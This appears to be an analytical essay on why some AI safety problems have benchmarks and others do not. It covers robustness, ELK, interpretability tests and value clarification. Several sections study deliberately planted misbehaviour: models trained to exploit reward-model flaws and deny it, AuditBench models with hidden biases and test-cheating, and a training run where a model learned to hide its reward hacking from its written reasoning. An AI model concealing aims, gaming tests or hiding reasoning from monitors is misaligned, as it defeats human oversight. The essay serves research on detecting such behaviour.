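Adversarial robustness, which has a standard benchmark, was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability, which lacks one, overtook it in 2023. This is the opposite of what we would expect if researchers chose subjects based on benchmark scores alone. The figure for interpretability is probably too low, because the classifier put "explainable AI", an older line of work on explaining models' predictions, in a separate class.

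Value clarification is not among the 17 subjects, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* allows a rough comparison. Its interpretability section has about 200 entries, some of them repeated. The closest headings to value clarification are one on whose values AI should follow, with nine entries, and one on deriving an AI's values from a social contract, with eight. Interpretability has about twelve times as many entries as these two headings combined. Adding work on written rules for models, on assistants that learn what people want and on fitting AI into existing human practices brings the total to 41, which reduces the ratio to about five. The difference in staff is larger. In 2025 the organisations that specialised in interpretability employed about 120 people, while the only one specialising in learning human values employed three.

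Some work on values falls under other categories. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* has a single heading for specifying values and teaching them to models, which covers the standard methods of training on people's ratings. The website for Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 lines of research that could help with the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify. But many of these, such as removing harmful text from training data, assume that developers already know which values they want. Philosophers and social scientists also study what people value, and a count of machine learning papers misses nearly all of this work.

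Arb Research admits another bias, toward "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. If the lack of a metric makes papers hard to write, counting papers exaggerates the neglect of problems without metrics, because some people thinking about them have nothing to publish.

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated a list of AI safety problems by importance, neglect and tractability. One was value clarification, which they defined narrowly as building AI systems that can do moral philosophy. They wrote that no one was working on it, and gave it the top rating for importance and the lowest for tractability. The problem had no metric and also looked very hard, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two kept people away.

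Interpretability may have avoided this partly because it has many small metrics, though no agreed one. Its largest line of work in Arb Research's list, with 44 entries, is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of simpler features. Researchers can measure how accurately the features reproduce the original activity and how few of them are active at once. Neither number measures whether anyone understands the model, but a student can improve both in an afternoon. The lack of an agreed metric may therefore matter less than the lack of any quick feedback.

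### Adversarial robustness: a benchmark and thousands of papers

Adversarial robustness has had nearly everything that value clarification lacks. Researchers noticed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, too small for a person to see, could make a neural network misname it. The usual version of the problem is easy to state. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and an attacker may change each value by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still names correctly under every permitted change:

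robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ]

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can try every change, so testers run the best attacks they have. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

For years this made the published scores unreliable. Researchers tested their own defences, often with weak attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied nine defences that ICLR had just accepted. They found that seven worked mainly by hiding the information that the usual attacks rely on. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly. RobustBench, a leaderboard launched in 2020, addressed this problem by running the same set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. The table gives approximate best scores against AutoAttack, including for models older than the leaderboard.

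| Year | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% |
| 2019 | 60% |
| 2020 | 66% |
| 2021 | 67% |
| 2023 | 71% |
| 2024 | 75% |

Ordinary accuracy on the same pictures is above 99% for the best models. Much of the gain in robustness came from larger networks and more training pictures, including millions of artificial ones. The robustness score rose by 22 points in the two years before the leaderboard and by nine in the four years after it. We can't attribute the slowdown to the leaderboard, because gains usually get harder as scores rise. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that even people would reach only about 90%, since some permitted changes turn the picture into a picture of something else.

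Carlini, who has broken more published defences than almost anyone, told alignment researchers in 2024 that the field had written some 9,000 papers in a decade and got nowhere. The score had risen by 31 points, but Carlini argued that defending against small changes to pixels was meant as a toy problem, a first step towards stopping real attackers, who can change whatever they like. After ten years the field had not solved the toy problem, and its methods had done little to protect language models against prompts written to make them break their rules. In 2025 Carlini and three co-authors warned that the newer problems are harder to define and to score, so another decade of work could achieve even less.

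Hendrycks and Woodside similarly wrote in 2022 that no model had human-level robustness, even on MNIST's handwritten digits. A shared metric attracted a great deal of effort and exposed false claims, but it did not make the problem easy and may have kept researchers working on the toy version longer than was useful.

### Protein structure: a long plateau, then a jump

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes from the sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

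The main score, GDT, lays the predicted shape over the real one and asks what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It then takes the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction that places 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the amino acids within those respective distances scores 60. A prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

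In the protein structure prediction contest, the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins, those unlike any with a known shape, stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold then reached nearly 60 in 2018. Its successor reached 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020, and 92 across all the proteins. Anyone assessing the contest's progress in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that a good metric was not helping.

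By 2018, several things had changed independently of the contest. Biologists had collected far more protein sequences, which contain clues about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. Other laboratories had measured about 170,000 structures, which AlphaFold could learn from. Neural networks had improved greatly, mostly through work on images and language, and DeepMind could afford to train large ones. The contest did let a company with little history in biology prove within months that its method worked, and it gave everyone else a reason to believe the result.

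CASP and robustness make it hard to blame slow progress on a missing metric. Protein structure researchers had an excellent score during their plateau and were waiting for data, computers and ideas. If they had lacked a score, people might well have blamed the plateau on that.

### A prize without a score

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tried to attract people to an alignment problem that had no metric. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to get a model to report honestly what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the standard example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners want it to tell them truthfully whether a robber has taken it, but the robber or the AI itself might tamper with the cameras.

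ARC imagines a model, the predictor, that forecasts what the cameras will show, and a second model, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, but two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal state into answers, while the human simulator gives the answers that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the cameras well enough to fool people, and human labelers would mislabel those cases. A test set made in the usual way would therefore give both reporters the same score.

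In place of a score, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set up a game between builders and a breaker:

1. An entrant describes a way of training the reporter.
2. ARC looks for a counterexample, a way the world could be in which this training would produce a dishonest reporter.
3. If a counterexample that ARC has already published defeats the proposal, the entrant does not qualify for a full prize.
4. If ARC needs a new counterexample, the entrant wins at least $5,000. ARC may publish the counterexample, and later entrants must then deal with it too.

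ARC offered $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

One entrant, Sam Marks, used the fact that the world usually changes gradually. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera, taking a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. The camera still catches the ninth attempt, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and nobody sees it. An honest reporter gives much the same answer both times, since the diamond is gone in each case. A human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes,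 so an honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, but nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, though most explored approaches it had already considered. It also admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

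A problem without a metric can attract people if someone offers money and attention. The counterexamples also served part of a benchmark's purpose, because each one ruled out a family of ideas that later entrants had to improve on. But they couldn't be used to rank the surviving ideas or measure how far any of them was from a solution. They also depended on a few people at ARC, who had to read every entry.

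ARC continued with theory. Later in 2022 it published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. At the time, ARC described this work as central to its approach to ELK. According to ARC's website, one of its researchers wrote that 2025 brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since 2022. That may well be true, but outsiders have no score they can use to check it.

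In 2026 ARC launched a contest that does have a score. Entrants receive the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine what it computes, and must estimate its average output over random inputs. An obvious approach is to run the network on N random inputs and take the average. The mean squared error is then

σ² / N

where σ² is the variance of the output, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. ARC wants methods that use the weights to do better for the same amount of computing. Its own methods already manage this for wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the network for the last round, which closed on 17 October, as 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide.

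When ARC announced the contest, it said its research had reached the point where hill climbing on clear metrics could help with some of its core problems. ARC had by then worked for four years without a score. The contest's score is still far from the original question, because the networks have random weights and so contain nothing learned that could be hidden. ARC hopes to master these networks first and then work out how to adapt its methods as a network is trained.

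### Rival explanations

ARC's history is an example of reverse causation, because better understanding of the problem led to the metric. If this is common, benchmarks will tend to exist for problems where research was already going well, and comparing these with other problems will make benchmarks look more useful than they are.

Commercial return also explains some of the pattern. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, with funding from most of the industry. This work improves products, even though much of it relies on people's opinions of the models' answers, which are a poor substitute for an answer key. Value clarification brings no comparable return, at least while customers are content with an assistant that follows instructions.

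The field is also young. There were nine safety papers in 2019, so most problems were bound to look neglected, whether or not they had a metric. Researchers can measure AI control fairly well by having one model attempt sabotage and recording how often the safeguards catch it. AI control still has only nine conference papers, probably because it is a few years old.

People may also avoid a problem because they think work on it is pointless or premature. Hendrycks and Woodside list several objections to value clarification, including that moral philosophy makes no progress and that more intelligent models will become good at it anyway. Someone who believes either would not take up value clarification just because it had a benchmark.

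The most direct evidence that a missing metric steers effort comes from researchers who cite it when explaining what they chose to study. In a 2026 post, Anthropic researchers explain why correcting known failures, such as deception, is a natural place to study AI systems that do alignment research. One reason is that many of these failures already have public benchmarks, whereas ELK and scalable oversight do not. Another is safety, since people may miss an automated researcher's mistakes on work that is hard to judge. If AI systems come to do much of the research, choices like this could matter more than the preferences of individual scientists.

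The explanations make different predictions, which data could separate.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing metric | Effort rises after a benchmark appears, but not before |
| Reverse causation | Effort or understanding rises first, and the benchmark follows |
| Commercial return | Companies neglect the problem more than universities do |
| Youth | Effort grows as a problem gets older, with or without a benchmark |
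| Difficulty | A new benchmark draws people in, but results stay poor for years |

The conference count is a good starting point because its data on every paper are public. A researcher could pick problems that gained a benchmark in a known year and match each with a similar problem that didn't. If the first group went from 20 papers a year to 60 and the second from 20 to 45, the estimated effect of the benchmarks would be (60 − 20) − (45 − 20), or 15 papers a year. This estimate is believable only if the two groups had been growing at the same rate before the benchmarks appeared. If the first group was already growing faster, reverse causation is the more likely explanation.

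A funder could run a cleaner test by listing 20 neglected problems for which a benchmark seems feasible, choosing ten at random and paying for benchmarks only for those. The two groups would then be roughly similar in difficulty, age and commercial appeal. The funder would need to measure progress without the new benchmark scores, since the other ten problems would have none. It could give experts pairs of papers on the same problem from different years, with the dates and any benchmark results removed, and ask which paper shows the better understanding. The experts would sometimes disagree, but this measure would apply equally to both groups.

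## Why is it hard to score whether a model has been understood?

Interpretability is the most common subject of AI safety papers, yet researchers have no agreed way to tell whether anyone has understood a model. Image benchmarks work because people can label what a photograph shows, but nobody can write down the correct explanation of a trained language model to check proposed explanations against. Researchers have used several substitutes, including networks whose workings they designed themselves and models in which they planted a flaw. These have exposed false explanations and unhelpful tools, but they often rank methods differently, partly because people mean different things by "understanding".

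### What would count as understanding?

Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that researchers who called their models interpretable often meant different things. One meaning is that a person can work through the model's whole calculation by hand, which is feasible for a short decision tree but not for a network with billions of numbers. Another is that a person knows what each part does, even if they can't follow all the parts at once. Researchers also use the word for explanations given afterward, such as a sentence about why a model refused a loan. That sentence can help the applicant even if it leaves out most of the calculation, but it is little use to an engineer who wants to know how the model will behave in untested situations.

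In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim compared ways of testing explanations. The most convincing test is to give the explanations to experts doing real work and see, for example, whether doctors catch more of a model's mistakes. An easier test asks ordinary people to do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's next answer. The easiest needs no people, because a computer calculates some property of the model, such as how few branches a decision tree has. Only this last kind is quick enough for a laboratory to run every hour, but it relies on the assumption that the property makes a model easier for people to understand, which the calculation doesn't test.

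### Convincing pictures from untrained networks

Saliency maps were an early warning that a convincing explanation can be false. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The simplest kind is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values and S is the network's score for a class, such as "bird". A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird looked right.

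Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test the maps without knowing the correct one. If a map explains what a network has learned, then destroying what it learned should change the map. Their first test works as follows:

1. Make a map of a picture using the trained network.
2. Replace the learned numbers in the layer nearest the output with random ones, and make the map again.
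3. Continue down through the layers until nothing learned remains.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so this one matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training pictures but could only guess on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how pictures relate to their labels.

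Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning. People had found the maps persuasive because they showed recognisable outlines, such as a bird's, but those outlines were already in the photograph.

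Even the comparison between maps depended on the measure. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the shape in the picture shows up regardless of what the network has learned. With one of these, integrated gradients, a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against "bird", became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layer. The map therefore seemed stable only if the comparison ignored the signs.

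A saliency map that passes the tests is not proven right, and a method's failure may depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both produced visibly different maps when the network was random instead of trained. The original tests therefore give less reason to prefer one method to the other than they first seemed to.

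Newer methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of several interpretability methods, including ones that intervene on the network, giving plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against stated alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

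### Building a network with a known answer

Researchers can get an answer key by writing the network themselves. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one for sorting a list, into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The program is then the correct explanation of the network, so researchers can run an interpretability method on the network and check whether it finds the parts that carry out each step.

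Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may succeed on them and fail elsewhere. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to address this with InterpBench, a set of small networks trained to follow known designs. Training gave the networks more realistic weights, and researchers could still check an explanation against the design. But these networks do only what a person could specify in advance. The models people most want to understand do things nobody knows how to program, so a good score on a known circuit is weak evidence that a method will work on them.

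### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

Much interpretability research since 2023 has used sparse autoencoders. Researchers turned to them because individual neurons, the simple numerical units in a network, seemed to have no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

When a language model reads a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In a sentence about a holiday in France, for example, the active entries might correspond to "Paris", "travel" and a few dozen other things, while about 65,000 others stay at zero. Training produces the entries, called features, and a person or a language model names each one by looking at the text that activates it.

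In the basic version, x is the original list, h is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the W and b values to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them.

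For several years, researchers mostly judged new sparse autoencoder designs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains why this proxy can mislead. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible list of activations its own entry. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

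A milder problem occurs in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. But the autoencoder can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", so that only one feature activates on that text. A researcher who finds the second feature will probably label it "mammal" and be confused when it doesn't activate on text about pigs.

SAEBench has eight measures, which the researchers applied to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One checks how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original list:

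(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

The score is (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H), where H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the list. If H is 2.0, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the score is 0.95. Another measure tests whether changing a few features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French. For a third measure, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which passages will activate that feature.

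The rankings differed between measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, did slightly worse than some rivals on the usual trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. But at typical sparsity levels it did best on five of the eight measures, mostly those that test whether features separate one concept from another. Researchers who chose designs by the usual trade-off could therefore have rejected the better one. Larger dictionaries also improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at separating concepts. Some of Matryoshka's advantage disappeared in a smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the eight measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

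Most of these tests still lack a full answer key, since people can list only a few of the concepts a language model might use. Board games are an exception, because researchers know the position of every piece after each move. In 2024 Karvonen and others tested autoencoders on networks trained only on the written moves of chess and Othello games. The autoencoders recovered much of the information about the positions, though less than simple classifiers trained on labelled positions.

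### Comparison with simple methods

A tool can do well against others of its kind and still be worse than something much simpler. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with ordinary alternatives at concept detection and steering. Concept detection means recognising from a model's internal activity whether a passage involves a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering means changing the internal activity so that the model brings the concept into its answers.

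They used 500 concepts for each test and had a language model write the examples. The detection test included deliberately confusing passages, which use a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

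An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a model can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question.

The best steering method was to ask the model to include the concept, and fine-tuning came second. Autoencoders were not competitive at steering or detection. One of the best detection methods was to average the model's internal activity over passages with the concept, then subtract the average over passages without it. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents the concept, and finding it takes only a small set of labelled examples.

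Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the autoencoder's features, its steering score came close to that of a standard form of fine-tuning. So the original result may be due more to bad labels than to bad features. But autoencoders were attractive largely because they could find concepts without labelled examples, and this method gives up some of that advantage.

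Steering is also an odd test of understanding, because people can get what they want from a model by asking for it, without knowing anything about how it works. Predicting what happens inside the model would be a closer test. Aaron Mueller and colleagues built a test of this kind, called MIB, in 2025. In part of it, researchers find the circuit for a task, meaning the parts of a model that perform it, and are scored on whether those parts can still perform the task when something else replaces the rest.

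The other part tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular quantity. In the sum 27 + 15, for example, the units add up to 12, so the model has to carry a one. A researcher who thinks a certain pattern of activity stores the carried digit can replace it with the corresponding activity from 21 + 13, where there is nothing to carry. If they are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Methods that used examples to learn where to look did best, while autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons.

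### Google DeepMind changes course

Such comparisons affected what researchers worked on. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A simple classifier trained on the model's raw activity detected these requests almost perfectly, even kinds absent from its training data. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds. The team said it would give autoencoders a lower priority.

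In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues went further, recommending a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a proxy task to measure progress, and trying the simplest method first. One such task is to extract a secret from a model trained to keep it.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition of fully understanding how networks compute. He argued that such understanding would be most valuable where behaviour alone can't distinguish good aims from bad ones. The choice of proxy task also affects which methods score well. Building a classifier for harmful requests requires labelled examples, so the task favours methods that learn from labels. A method for discovering problems that nobody has thought of could score worse on that task and still be worth having. To test it fairly,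 researchers need a task in which the person searching does not know what there is to find.

### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a task in 2025. They made a model organism, a model with a flaw that its makers deliberately trained into it, and asked other researchers to find the flaw. The hidden aim concerned reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving better grades to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a language model to exploit such mistakes, whatever its users wanted:

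1. The model read a large number of invented documents, which described the mistakes and claimed that AI systems exploit them.
2. The researchers trained it to exploit most of the mistakes in its own answers, but kept a few out of this training.
3. They trained it not to admit its aim when people tried to get a confession.

The model also exploited the mistakes from the second group, though it had encountered them only in the documents. This suggested it had acquired a general aim and not just a list of habits.

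Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts, such as ones that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it did not discover the aim.

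The game shows that people can find a hidden aim they know nothing about beforehand, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability tools, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and only one team had neither. Marks's essay *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* points out that the training documents more or less state the model's aim, so anyone who finds one learns most of the answer. It also says that the unusual training made the model stranger and less coherent than a realistic one.

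Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents that start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same search with different tools and compare the success rates. Marks proposes using those rates to measure the field's progress. This would require more than one model organism, because developers would otherwise end up tuning their agents on the same model they use as the test.

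### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain conversations, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, so there are four models for each behaviour.

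An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess correct. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in 16 attempts on each model.

| Tool available, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
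| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent underused them. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have made the model continue raw text, it never did.

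Tools that examine the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with some models. When the model was one biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance. But it found the bias in 15 attempts with each of two prompting tools.

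The agent can also fail to use the right evidence after a tool finds it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent's success rate therefore depends on its own skill as well as the tool's quality. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and a stronger one might produce a different ranking of the tools.

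The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents. It was 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, and there no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Making a model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates above 80%. This is probably because it prompted them to produce similar documents. Training can also produce unintended flaws, which do not come with documents describing them.

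So the 58% in the table is not an estimate of how often an audit would catch a dangerous model. The scoring is also generous, since an agent can make nine false accusations and still succeed. Marks suggests testing auditors on flaws that arose by accident in released models, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. That would be more realistic, but auditors could be scored only on flaws that people had already noticed.

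### Are single neurons understandable after all?

In autumn 2026, researchers reopened the question of whether individual neurons can be understood, which had led the field to sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic rated how well people could explain the neurons of a small language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

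Arora, Wu and colleagues had given the idea some support in January 2026, when they found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. But the 90% depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who knows this history may count one job that grew, instead of the two they might count from the final neuron alone. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such decisions and warns against trying to optimise it.

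In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Text about both religion and computer security activates this neuron, but its output has one simple meaning.

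A third approach is to count how many neurons matter at any moment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off all but the strongest neurons in a model and measured how much worse it predicted text. Keeping about 8% of the neurons raised the error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or part of a word rose about twentyfold, to roughly 290,000.

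These findings can all be true because they concern different questions. Researchers could settle part of the dispute with a shared test of prediction. They would pick neurons and autoencoder features at random from the same model, along with random mixtures of neurons as a control. One group would write a short description of each, based on its activity on some of the text. Another group, or a language model, would use only the descriptions to predict activity on new text. If the predictions were as good for neurons as for autoencoder features, and much better than for the random mixtures, neurons would be a reasonable unit to study. Nobody would have to decide whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one job. Tigges and colleagues already run tests of this kind on neurons, so the main thing missing is an agreement to use the same test for every kind of unit.

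Such a test would not show that anyone understood the whole model, since a person might be unable to combine 290,000 descriptions even if they were all accurate. It would also check the descriptions only on the text it used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour. A description that predicts a neuron perfectly on ordinary text may fail in the rare situation where the neuron matters most.

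Practical tests avoid some of these problems. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The natural next step is to test the same AuditBench agent with neurons in some runs and autoencoder features in others.

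### When the score teaches a model to hide

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is far easier than studying their neurons. The reasoning can reveal reward hacking, where a model scores well in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A developer might therefore count how often the reasoning mentions shortcuts and penalise the model for each mention. But the count is a proxy for reward hacking, because a model can lower it by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them.

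Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which such a penalty affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

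If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, it took 126 at the end. The number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, most of the drop in hacking-related words came from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty was therefore probably the cause, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Anyone judging that run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that cheating was becoming much rarer.

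## Why is there no test set for what people value?

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the tool finds it. Value clarification has no equivalent test, because nobody knows in advance what a person would conclude after thinking a question through. Researchers have built many tests of AI systems' moral judgement, but most score how closely a model's answers match what people already say. The closest measures of whether people have worked out what they want come from medicine, and medical researchers disagree about how well those measures work.

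### Four things a test could score

Suppose Ruth, whose father has early dementia, asks an AI model whether to move him into a care home against his wishes. A test could score at least four different abilities:

- predicting what Ruth, or most people, would say
- matching the spread of opinion, so that if 60% of people would move him and 40% would not, the model's answers divide in the same way
- reasoning well about the question, whatever the model concludes
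- helping Ruth reach an answer that she would still endorse after learning more and thinking longer

Only helping Ruth reach such an answer is value clarification. Tests of how well a model predicts or matches opinions use what people think now as the answer key. A reasoning test measures the model's own thinking, but a model could write an excellent analysis that leaves Ruth as confused as before.

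A test that scores agreement with people's present answers can't reward an improvement on them. Suppose a test has 100 moral questions, the key records what people say today, and people would change ten of their answers on reflection. A model that gives the answers people would reach on reflection scores 90%, while one that repeats today's opinions scores 100%. Asking more people only makes the record of today's opinions more precise. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. Nearly everyone now regards the change as an improvement, but a test built on the 1958 answers would mark approval as wrong.

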